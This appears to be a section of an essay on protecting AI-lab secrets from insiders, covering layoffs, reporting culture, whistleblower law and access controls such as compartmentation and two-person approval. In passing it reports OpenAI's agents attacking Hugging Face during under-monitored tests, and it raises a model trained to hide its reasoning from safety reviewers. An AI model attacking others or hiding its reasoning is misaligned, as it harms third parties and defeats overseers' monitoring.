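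If most thefts happen just before people leave, a company can focus its checks on those weeks. Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, estimated how far back a company should look. They took 26 cases with exact dates, fitted a curve to the time between each insider's last theft and departure, and simulated more cases from the curve. About 70% of last thefts fell within the final 60 days of employment, and slightly more than 30% within the final three weeks.

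The curve fitted the data poorly, and both studies cover only thieves who ended up in court, so the percentages are rough. An employer that catches a thief's last theft may still miss earlier ones. A 60-day check would have missed the uploads at the centre of Linwei Ding's trial, which he made months before he resigned from Google.

In a layoff, unlike a resignation, the company knows about the departure first. It can check the logs of the people on its list and remove their access before they have any reason to copy files. It loses this advantage if employees find out early. If the news leaks that a lab of 5,000 people will cut 10% of its jobs, and the lab takes two months to name who is leaving, all 5,000 have two months to consider saving copies of their work, and investigators have 5,000 people to check instead of 500.

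### Do layoffs lead to data breaches?

There is almost no direct evidence. Tran, Do and colleagues (2024), in *The Impacts of Layoffs Announcement on Cybersecurity Breaches*, suggest several reasons why breaches might follow layoffs, including revenge by laid-off employees and attacks by outsiders who think the company has treated its workers badly. The paper doesn't test these hypotheses against records of breaches. In August 2024, IT Brew's *Binghamton team looks for correlation between layoffs and data loss* reported that the researchers planned to spend much of the following academic year on tests, but they don't seem to have published results.

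In *From Departure to Breach*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2024) identified companies' IT employees from their job titles and found that companies with higher turnover among these employees were more likely to suffer data breaches. Hiring replacements didn't remove the association, perhaps because new staff take time to learn a company's systems. But the study measured all turnover, including people who left for better jobs. The turnover also may not have caused the breaches, since a badly run company may both lose IT staff and neglect its security.

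Any study of layoffs will have the same difficulty separating their effects from those of financial trouble. Companies tend to lay people off when their finances deteriorate, as Weingarden found, and they are likely to postpone security spending at the same time. A convincing study would compare companies in similar financial trouble, some of which cut jobs and some of which cut other costs. Even that study would provide little evidence about AI secrets, because the breaches that companies have to disclose mostly involve personal data and don't include training methods that former employees remember.

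### Cuts at Meta and xAI

Some of the recent cuts affected people who work directly on AI models. In September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 of the workers who label data and teach its Grok models how to respond, according to Business Insider. The next month Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at its long-established research group, FAIR, but spared the new team building its most advanced models, Axios reported. Meta seems to have kept the people whose knowledge was most valuable to rivals, whether or not it had security in mind.

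The much larger layoff of 2026 began with a plan called Project OT, for Organisation Transformation. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that executives planned in January for AI agents to take over much of the company's daily work, supervised by smaller human teams. They considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, with layoffs in May and November. On 20 May Meta laid off 10% of its employees. It had called off planning for the November layoffs the night before. By then staff were in open revolt, and internal data suggested that the agents weren't delivering the expected gains.

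Meta also moved about 7,000 people to other jobs, many of them in its AI division. In June, Zuckerberg told staff that the company had made "mistakes" and that he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year, according to IANS's *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (2026). Morale remained low, and Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, describes a culture that had turned "mercenary". If that is right, Meta's staff now have less loyalty to keep them from accepting a rival's offer.

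No public report seems to link a theft of secrets to any of these layoffs, but two less serious failures are on record. The first is that the plan leaked to Reuters, which saw several internal documents and spoke to people who knew about the project, about 18 months after Meta had fired some 20 people for leaking. We don't know who supplied the documents or why, but ordinary engineers presumably couldn't open plans for laying off their colleagues, so the source may well have been senior or have worked in personnel.

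The other failure came from monitoring. In April Meta began recording US employees' clicks, keystrokes and browsing to train AI agents. Many staff believed they were being used to train their replacements, and more than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme. Meta suspended it on 22 June after private conversations and performance data accidentally became accessible to all staff. The company said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. No laid-off employee was involved in the exposure, which happened because Meta had collected a huge amount of sensitive information about its workforce and failed to secure it.

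### Laying people off securely

Moore, McIntire and colleagues set out a procedure for departures in which the personnel department tells the IT staff who is leaving. IT then checks what that person has accessed and reports anything suspicious to whoever is responsible for the data. Together they decide what to do, and the company raises the matter in the exit interview. The procedure depends on employees having agreed, when they were hired, to such checks and to the company's ownership of their work. For a layoff, a lab would need to add a few steps and change the order.

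| Step | What protects the secrets | What it can cost the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing people | Few people see the list | Managers who know someone's work may have no say |
| Checking downloads | Investigators review at least the last 60 days before anyone hears the news | Innocent people may face questions on a very bad day |
| Giving notice | Everyone affected hears on the same day | No time to prepare |
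| Removing access | Accounts close during the conversation; IT replaces shared passwords and stops AI agents running under the person's account | Sudden loss of contacts, messages and personal files |
| Returning devices | The company collects laptops, phones and badges at once | An escort to the door can feel like an accusation |
| Paying severance | Payment depends on returning company files | Pressure to sign quickly |

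Investigators can manage the checks if the list stays secret. If all 500 people on it were honest, the hypothetical detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about five of them. Investigators could talk to each person flagged before drawing conclusions.

The conflict between speed and dignity is sharpest when a company decides when to remove laid-off employees' access. Thi Tran, who leads the research on layoffs and breaches, warns in Binghamton University's *Are mass layoffs and data breaches connected?* that some companies "try to be nice" by announcing layoffs first and removing access later, which gives a vengeful employee an opportunity to retaliate. But moving too fast can also make an employee vengeful, as with the chief information officer who hacked the company that had thrown him out.

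US law makes this harder because it generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In the simulation, 70% of last thefts happened in those same 60 days. A company can give the required notice and still reduce the risk of theft by keeping people on the payroll without access to its systems. CNBC reported that Meta did this with the AI staff it cut in October 2025, who had about a month of paid notice but lost their internal access.

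Other kindnesses barely weaken security. A manager can deliver the news and stay to answer questions, instead of letting people learn it from an email and a locked account. The company can cut off access to code and documents immediately but leave people a limited account for saying goodbye, and it can help them retrieve family photographs from a work laptop. Tran also told IT Brew that companies should explain their financial losses and the need to restructure, so that people understand the decision isn't personal. Greenberg's findings in factories suggest that this advice is sound, at least if the explanation is true.

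Asking more managers which jobs to cut should produce better and fairer decisions, but each extra manager could start a rumour. A lab could reduce the conflict between fairness and secrecy by agreeing the criteria openly and keeping only the names secret.

Severance pay gives a departing employee something to lose after the job ends, which keeps S above zero. It should be conditional on the employee returning files and keeping trade secrets. If the terms also forbid criticism, as OpenAI's old exit terms did, an otherwise reasonable agreement attracts press coverage.

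### Laid off or hired away

None of these steps makes people forget what they know. A researcher who is laid off or hired away by a rival may remember which experiments failed, and can save a new employer months of work without copying a file.

Layoffs carry different risks from losing employees to a rival. A company chooses whom to lay off, so it can keep the employees who know the most, but a rival will want to hire exactly those people. Laid-off employees are more likely to be angry and to need work quickly than those a rival hires, who may have no complaint but are given a reason to be useful to their new employer by good pay.

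A rival can also take a whole team. In 21 of the 48 thefts that Moore, Cappelli and colleagues studied, an ambitious leader recruited or guided insiders. The head of one securities firm's public finance department got his employees to collect documents, submitted everyone's resignations over a weekend, and started work with them at a competitor the following week. Only 10% of the cases with such a leader showed signs of dissatisfaction, compared with 33% of those where insiders acted mainly alone. Treating employees better would therefore probably do less to prevent this kind of departure, though a sudden rise in requests for access might reveal it.

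Layoffs can make the researchers who keep their jobs more willing to talk to recruiters. Some also leave over how a company reorganises. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research since 2013, left at the end of 2025 to launch a start-up after Meta had him report to Alexandr Wang, its new AI chief. Nobody has accused him of taking secrets, but he still has the experience he gained in 12 years at Meta.

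A lab can at least pay people to wait before joining a competitor, while their knowledge goes out of date. If better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, as in the estimate cited in the first section, the methods known to someone who left two months ago need about 19% more computing power than the lab's latest ones. After six months, they need about 68% more. Progress won't be that smooth, and some insights stay valuable for years. California, where many frontier labs are based, also generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so the lab would have to make waiting attractive. Paying researchers whom rivals are recruiting would protect more secrets than paying the marketers it lays off.

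## Does fear of punishment hide security problems?

A company can learn about some security problems only if an employee reports them. Logs record file transfers, but they don't show that a researcher said too much to a stranger at a conference, or that a recruiter asked unusually detailed questions about training methods. Employees also notice weak controls, such as an old account that still has full access, and may do so long before an attacker does.

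Reports of security problems are most useful when they come early. *Encouraging Organisational Information Security Incident Reporting* (Ballreich, Volkamer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of leaked login details. If the employee admits the leak quickly, security staff can disable the account before anyone misuses it.

Fear of punishment can also help spies. A spy can use one copied file to start blackmailing an employee, but this works only if the employee expects the company to react harshly. An employee who expects a fair hearing can go to the security team at once, and the spy then has nothing to threaten them with.

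### More recorded errors on better-led wards

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, expected well-led hospital teams to make fewer drug errors. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) compared eight units at two teaching hospitals. For six months, investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Staff separately answered a survey about their unit and its nurse manager.

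The units recorded between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days. Units whose staff rated their manager's coaching more highly tended to record more errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Either good managers led to more mistakes, or their staff admitted more of them.

The second explanation fits the details better. For errors that were known only because someone volunteered them, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that investigators also found in the charts, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Another researcher, who hadn't seen the error counts, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

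The study covered just eight units, and only 55% of the staff returned the survey. Edmondson also acknowledges that the study can't separate the errors people made from the errors that were discovered, so we don't know whether the open units were safer.

Security teams have the same difficulty. Suppose staff at one lab make 40 security mistakes a quarter and report 30 of them, while staff at another make 60 and report 12. The second lab looks safer because it has fewer reports, but it doesn't know about 48 of its mistakes, compared with 10 at the first. A lab could do its own version of the chart review by checking what share of the incidents its investigators find had already been reported by staff. If that share falls after a dismissal, people are probably hiding more.

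Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, introduced the idea of team psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can admit errors, ask for help or raise problems without the others embarrassing, rejecting or punishing them. She studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Differences in psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation in how much teams reported behaviour such as seeking feedback and discussing errors. The figure was 35% when outside observers rated this behaviour, which is more trustworthy because different people rated safety and behaviour. Neither figure shows that safety caused the behaviour, since handling errors well may also make a team feel safe.

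Differences between teams in the company accounted for about 39% of the variation in individuals' answers about psychological safety. Edmondson found similar differences between wards of the same hospital. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), she described the reporting climate as "very much a local phenomenon" in groups of four to 20 people. One research team at an AI lab may therefore report security problems that the team next door would not, and a company-wide speech about openness might not change that.

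### Why people hide mistakes

After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, a review panel found that many workers thought colleagues kept quiet about safety issues partly because they feared blame or retaliation. *The Honesty Penalty* (Sloof, Tait and van de Ven, 2026) cites this case and studies the problem in two laboratory experiments with real money.

Each team had two workers and a manager. The workers did separate tasks and learned privately whether they had made a mistake. If either worker had made one, the team's ambitious project was certain to fail, but a worker who admitted a mistake gave the manager the chance to switch to a safer project that paid everyone more. The manager could then deduct money from either worker. Workers hid 34% of their mistakes in the first experiment and 43% in the second.

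In the first experiment, managers took more money from a worker who disclosed a mistake than from one who concealed it, although they tended to be more lenient with the team as a whole when someone disclosed. Each worker therefore did best by leaving the other to disclose. The deductions were too small to fully explain why workers kept quiet, and Sloof and colleagues suspect that people also wanted to look competent. If so, a lab that promises not to punish mistakes will get more reports, but some mistakes will still go unreported.

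The researchers had also expected people to hide more when a mistake cost the team more, but that didn't happen in either experiment. This is mildly encouraging for AI labs, although no participant could lose anything close to the value of a model's weights.

Research on security incidents suggests the same thing, but it relies more on what people say they would do. *Predictors of employees' cyber incident reporting intention*, published in August 2026, surveyed 818 employees of Dutch public bodies about hypothetical incidents. Those who felt psychologically safe were more willing to report them. People were less willing to report incidents that seemed minor, which is a problem for a lab because a spy's first approach is likely to seem minor.

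Some employees aren't afraid to report security problems but don't know what to report. In interviews at an industrial company for *When technology is not enough* (2025), most people said they would feel safe reporting an incident, and most knew about the button for reporting phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. But most didn't know how to report anything else, or what was worth reporting. An AI lab would need to tell its staff what to report, including things like an unusually curious recruiter.

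Punishment can reduce security mistakes. In a CREST experiment, participants who lost performance pay for falling for simulated phishing emails became harder to fool, but they were also more anxious and thought the treatment less fair. A short training message also worked, without those effects. The experiment didn't measure whether people would report a real phishing email. If punishment cut a lab's mistakes from 100 to 70 but also cut the share that staff reported from 80% to 40%, unreported mistakes would rise from 20 to 42.

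### Making honesty the cheaper choice

A company can be strict about concealment and lenient about mistakes. Suppose an employee who has made a mistake compares the penalty for reporting it with the expected penalty for hiding it, which is p × S in the first section's inequality. In this invented example, dismissal counts as a penalty of 100 and a reprimand as a penalty of 5.

| Company's policy | Cost of reporting | Chance of discovery if hidden | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
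|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal either way | 100 | 10% | 10 | Hide |
| Dismissal either way, more monitoring | 100 | 50% | 50 | Hide |
| Reprimand either way | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | Hide |
| Reprimand if reported, dismissal if hidden | 5 | 10% | 10 | Report |

If employees face the same penalty whether they report a security problem they caused or get caught hiding it, they can expect less punishment by hiding it, unless discovery is certain. Many people would still own up out of conscience, especially if they faced only a reprimand. Monitoring can also encourage honesty by raising the chance of discovery, but only if the company treats people who report themselves much better than people it catches.

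Ballreich and colleagues propose something close to the last policy. Their information text reminds employees of their duty to report incidents, and limits sanctions for causing one to gross negligence or intent. They tested versions of the text on 257 people online, and a German energy company then sent the best one to its staff. Only 24 employees gave feedback, too few to show whether reporting improved. British guidance is similar. The National Cyber Security Centre says organisations should never punish innocent mistakes, according to Computer Weekly. NHS England's *A just culture guide for information governance and cyber security* says more cautiously that error "freely admitted" doesn't normally lead to a sanction.

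### How aviation limits penalties

American aviation has had a system like this since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report safety problems in confidence to NASA instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them or suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned. FAA (2021), the agency's current guidance, covers reports of potential problems as well as actual ones.

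If the FAA later finds that the person broke a rule, it can waive the penalty as long as they sent the report within ten days. *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, by the law firm Shackelford, explains that the waiver does not erase the violation. According to NASA, the violation must also have been inadvertent, and the person must have had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't apply to accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports of those to the authorities with the person's name.

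An AI lab could offer similar terms to an employee who sends an email to the wrong address, loses a laptop or realises they described an unpublished method at a party. It wouldn't have to excuse anyone who copied secrets for a rival. An employee's report also shouldn't end an investigation, because a thief could confess to a small accident to hide a large theft.

Deliberate shortcuts are harder to deal with. A researcher who knowingly breaks a rule by moving files to a personal laptop to meet a deadline wouldn't qualify for aviation's waiver. But the lab badly needs to know about the laptop. It could offer a smaller penalty to people who report their own shortcuts, and fix whatever made the approved system too slow.

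Confidentiality is also harder to protect inside one company. If only three people worked on a project, removing the name from a report does little to hide who wrote it. NASA has no power to punish pilots, whereas a lab's security team usually works closely with the people who decide whom to fire. Sending reports to an outside body would help, but that body would then hold a list of the lab's weaknesses.

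### OpenAI's leaders heard the warnings

Employees started warning OpenAI about its security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to the Reuters investigation that AsiaOne carried in November 2026. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised concerns with top executives and the board. The staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. They cited the shared code repository as one example.

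Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Three sources told Reuters that changes researchers made to internal testing tools did not always go through regular security reviews, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it now does such reviews periodically.

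A New York Times report that September, carried in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), described a more specific warning that two employees emailed to executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They said the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company took no extra precautions after that.

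OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It also pointed to its restrictions on access to sensitive work. It told the Times that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times' summary of the same story (2026).

These warnings aren't evidence that fear kept OpenAI's staff quiet. Employees put their concerns in writing and took them to the company's leaders, and 394 of them later signed a petition for slowing down. The main problem in these accounts is that the leaders heard the warnings and did too little, which a promise not to punish anyone would not have fixed.

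Reporters can describe only the warnings that somebody gave, because employees who noticed a problem and said nothing left no emails about it. The formal warning that Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received for his security memo may have discouraged some of them from speaking up.

Employees who don't fear punishment may also stop reporting problems if the company ignores their warnings. Ballreich and colleagues list a lack of faith in the organisation's response among the reasons employees don't report incidents. An engineer whose last three warnings changed nothing may reasonably decide that a fourth isn't worth the time.

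Hindsight makes the executives look worse too. A large lab presumably receives many warnings, most of which aren't followed by a disaster, and reporters are much more likely to hear about one that was. We also don't know whether better monitoring would have stopped the agents. It would be fairer to look at all the security warnings OpenAI received in a year and check how many it investigated, how long it took, and whether it told the employees what it decided.

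### The 2024 exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI's former employees had a more direct reason to stay quiet. Until May 2024, people who left had 60 days to sign exit papers like those Daniel Kokotajlo refused, or lose their vested equity, which for many was worth more than their salary. The agreement banned them from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and they couldn't reveal that it existed. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the sales where they could cash out their equity.

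This made people who no longer feared dismissal less likely to describe OpenAI's weaknesses in public. It did little to protect trade secrets, which confidentiality agreements already covered.

After Vox published the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to equity. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the threat, removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers, and released most former employees from the ban.

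The "Right to Warn" letter from AI companies' current and former employees followed in June. It asked the companies to make four promises:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

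Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee. These partly met the second request, but a company hotline doesn't give employees a channel to a regulator. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later that year.

Anthropic had also used some exit agreements that forbade criticism, and it promised in 2024 not to enforce those terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its later commitments to let staff anonymously report breaches of its safety policy, to protect them from retaliation, and not to use contracts that discourage anyone from raising safety concerns in public. The study scored these commitments at 90% for a culture of speaking up, but it assessed the written policy, and what happens when someone uses that policy may differ.

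No major lab seems to have accepted the letter's last request. Joshua Achiam objected that publishing confidential material can itself be dangerous. His objection is serious, because an attacker can learn about a weak control from a warning about it. But if employees can never take a warning outside the company, its leaders can ignore it indefinitely.

### What a US employer may not punish

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Several laws protect people who report problems at AI companies.

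California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most specific. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

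SB 53 also addresses ignored warnings by requiring large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on what the company has done about each report. These rules make it harder for executives to forget a warning, although they can still disagree with it.

An older California law protects employees in any job who tell the government or a manager about something they reasonably believe is illegal. Under federal rules, companies may not stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. These rules could cover a report that a company lied to investors about its security. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally discouraged reports to the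 agency.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't guarantee that they will keep their jobs. Federal labour law protects employees other than supervisors and managers when they discuss pay and working conditions with one another, as Meta's staff did when they complained about the recording of their keystrokes.

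Here is roughly how these laws would apply in California:

| What the employee does | Protection from punishment |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells the attorney general that a model could help someone build a biological weapon | Yes, if the danger meets SB 53's threshold |
| A product engineer gives the same warning | Not under SB 53, unless risk is part of the job; yes if they reasonably believe the company is breaking the law |
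| Anyone tells the SEC that the company misled investors about security | Yes |
| An engineer tells the board that too many people can read the code | Usually not, because lax access is rarely illegal |
| A researcher tells METR about a risk without permission | Usually not, because METR isn't a government body |
| Anyone gives a reporter confidential test results | Usually not |
| An employee admits to losing a laptop | Usually not, because the company can punish the loss |

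The people at OpenAI who warned about its shared repository would probably have had little protection. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights and to follow those rules, so a safety employee could report a company for ignoring them. But OpenAI says the repository contains no weights.

A federal bill would close part of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a version in the House. It would protect employees and contractors who tell their managers, regulators or Congress about security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, whether or not the lapse is illegal. Neither version seems to have become law by December 2026. Even if Congress passed the bill, an employee who gave the same warning to a newspaper or an outside evaluator would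 still risk being fired.

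## Which protections do not depend on suspecting staff?

A company can protect its most valuable files by giving access only to people who need them, without deciding whom to distrust. This lowers b in the first section's inequality. These controls also hinder a blackmailed engineer or an intruder using an honest employee's account.

### Limiting what one person can do

Compartmentation, or need-to-know access, limits how much one thief can take. Suppose a lab has ten secrets. If every employee can read everything, one thief can take all ten. If each employee can reach only one, assigned at random, one thief gets one secret, and five thieves together get about four (10 × (1 − 0.9⁵)). Compartmentation also limits what careless employees can reveal. It does little to stop someone who steals from their own project, as most of the insiders studied by Moore, Cappelli and colleagues did. It also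 limits executives and system administrators less, because they need access to many compartments.

Approval by two people protects the model weights from anyone acting alone. In a May 2025 report on its security, Anthropic says that an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* argues that even small labs can afford such a system.

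If one employee in 1,000 would help to steal the weights, both employees would be willing in about one in a million randomly chosen pairs. But a thief who can choose the approver will choose a friend, and a colleague who approves 30 requests a week may stop reading them. A lab could have the software pick the approver, and occasionally send a fake request to see whether anyone refuses it. Two people working together can still steal the weights, and so can one person who lies convincingly to the approver.

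Limiting how fast data can leave a system helps protect model weights because the files are so large. Anthropic has such limits on the systems that hold its weights, though it called them preliminary and expected to tighten them. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and the limit were one gigabyte an hour, copying them out would take about 83 days, which would give the security team time to notice. The limit slows even an administrator with full access, unless that administrator can also change it or carry out a disk. It doesn't protect training methods, because a 50-kilobyte description would get out in under a second.

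A lab can also put its most sensitive work in a separate code repository, a locked room or a network with no internet connection. This keeps out most employees and hackers, but people with access can still photograph a screen or tell a rival or a reporter what they remember.

Decoys are a useful addition. Anthropic (2026) lists fake model weights among the measures it planned in 2024. Honest employees have almost no reason to open them, so there are few false alarms. Suppose a lab has five thieves and 4,995 innocent employees. If a decoy caught only one thief, and one in 10,000 innocent employees opened it by mistake, about two-thirds of its alarms would be right, compared with 8% for the detector in the section on surveillance.

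### What the labs have built

OpenAI calls its version "tenting". Staff need clearance to work on a project or discuss it with the people on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The company used this system while developing its o1 model, codenamed Strawberry. It also keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves a connection. Its offices now have turnstiles and "tented spaces", and private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules, as Constantin reports from the Financial Times.

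The tents seem to have left a large gap in security, because an engineer who couldn't discuss a project at lunch might still have been able to read its code in OpenAI's shared repository. AsiaOne reported that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, now leads an effort to secure the company's internal systems. One source said he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. If so, OpenAI considered the problem serious enough to take many engineers off other work even before anyone found the recorder.

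Meta's superintelligence researchers work in a Menlo Park building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Huang's *The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs* describes two layers of security and badges with special privileges. A closed building reduces overheard conversations and casual visits, but it doesn't separate the researchers inside from one another.

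Anthropic has published the most about its controls, including which insiders they may not stop. Its security standard covers "basic" insiders, meaning people with no access to systems that process the weights. Anyone who has that access, or can request it temporarily, is a "sophisticated" insider. The standard excludes these insiders, along with anyone working for a state. An employee can therefore count as sophisticated because of their job, regardless of skill. Two-person approval restricts these employees, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it would stop them.

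Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it put the standard into effect. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for states. The narrower promise leaves out the people best placed to take the weights, but it may be more honest, since RAND doesn't expect SL3 security to stop a state's recruit. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company probably falls short even of this narrower standard. Outsiders can't easily check, although Anthropic says outside auditors reviewed an early design and suggested important improvements.

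Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a much higher standard once AI can do the work of a lab's whole research staff. Labs should then be able to show that even a malicious insider with the greatest possible access couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require strong controls on everyone, up to the chief executive. But the recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

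### Slower research and missing information

Explaining why it rewrote its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it put these protections in place with a reasonable burden on its operations, but that higher levels of protection might be impossible for one company to achieve. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated research environments and was running real workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, according to its safety roadmap (Anthropic (2026)). A published result would be very useful, because most claims about such losses are anecdotes.

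Anecdotes also suggest that restricting access to information slows work. Tenting frustrated some OpenAI teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. An employee quoted by Design & Reuse said "you either had everything or nothing". If access requests take each of a lab's 5,000 employees ten minutes a day, the lab loses the work of about 104 full-time employees.

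Compartmentation also leads to duplicated work, because teams can't learn from failures they don't hear about. If ten teams each spend a month on the same bad idea, the lab wastes nine months of work.

The most dangerous drawback of limiting access is that safety staff may not see what they need to judge. Someone who can test only the finished model may not discover that its training rewarded it for hiding its reasoning. A lab can give safety reviewers access to every project, but they then become some of the most attractive targets for a spy. As a compromise, the lab can let them examine any training run from a secure room but not take copies away. Anthropic redacts its public safety roadmap but gives all full-time employees the complete version, so its staff can at least see which protections are missing.

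### The Manhattan Project

The US programme that built the first atomic bombs is the best-known test of compartmentation. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were helping to make. Army security officers also read the mail at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, and had agents follow the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer.

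The Soviet Union got the design anyway. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, worked on the plutonium bomb and gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it in 1945. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, independently passed on overlapping information. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of parts he had worked on. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of the American one. Historians often estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

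But Los Alamos was the least compartmented part of the project. Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves to let its scientists discuss their work across divisions, because they were unlikely to solve the problem otherwise. Greenglass, who knew little beyond his workshop, gave the Soviets only crude drawings, which mainly helped confirm what the physicists had told them. Compartmentation seems to have limited what Greenglass could give away, but not what Fuchs could, because Fuchs needed the secret to do his job. Moscow could also check each spy's information against the others'.

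We can't tell how much more the Soviets would have learned without compartmentation. But strict compartmentation failed to protect the central design, even with heavy surveillance. An AI lab faces the same difficulty, since the researchers who improve its training methods have to know them. Fuchs and Hall also acted mainly out of political conviction, so better treatment would probably not have stopped them.

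Secrecy created a safety problem too. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, workers were storing the material without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit, and Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman to help fix it. Feynman later recalled that the army first had to agree to tell the plant's staff how the material behaved.

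Feynman also ran a group of young soldiers who did calculations at Los Alamos, at first without knowing what they were for. By his account, they finished three problems in nine months, then nine in three months after he got permission to tell them about the bomb. But the group also found better ways to organise the work, and Feynman was telling this as an entertaining story decades later, so we shouldn't treat the ninefold increase in speed as a measure of how much secrecy had slowed them.

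### Do impersonal controls do less harm to trust?

It seems plausible that staff resent protections less when these don't single anyone out. A lock that applies to everyone does not imply that any particular person is suspected, while a security team that reads one person's messages presumably suspects that person. A little experimental evidence supports this. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment on control, described in the section on monitoring, agents gave much less when the principal chose to impose a small minimum. This reaction largely disappeared when the experimenters set the same minimum. The agents seem to have resented the principal's distrust more than the restriction.

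Nobody seems to have tested this in an AI lab, or compared restricted access with surveillance of the same staff. Restrictions may also do harm. Some of the saboteurs Band and colleagues studied became disgruntled after losing access or status they were used to. Tents also divide colleagues into those trusted with a secret and those left out. A lab can give less offence by restricting new projects from the start, so that fewer people lose access they already have, and by applying the rules to executives, as Meta seems to do with its building.

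As the earlier tracing calculation showed, tighter access also leaves fewer innocent people under suspicion after a leak. This advantage over surveillance doesn't depend on how staff feel.

The labs are pursuing both approaches. OpenAI promises "continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its systems, intellectual property and models. Anthropic wants to reach an "eyes on everything" state by January 2027, with central records of all critical AI development and AI that searches them for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. Recording what happens to a training run is less intrusive than reading private messages, but staff may not notice the difference if the same AI flags them by name.

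### Why nuclear workers accept intrusive checks

People who work with American nuclear weapons and materials undergo far more checks than most AI researchers. The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program requires medical and psychological checks, yearly reviews by supervisors and security officials, and random drug and alcohol tests. Commercial nuclear plants must run enough random tests each year to cover at least half their workforce. These rules are in federal regulations, which anyone can read before applying for a job.

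The penalties are public too. At a commercial plant, a worker generally loses access for at least 14 days after a first positive drug test and for at least five years after a second. Someone who tampers with a test loses access permanently. A worker can demand a review, and the plant must explain the grounds for its decision and let the worker respond. The reviewer can't be someone who helps run the testing programme.

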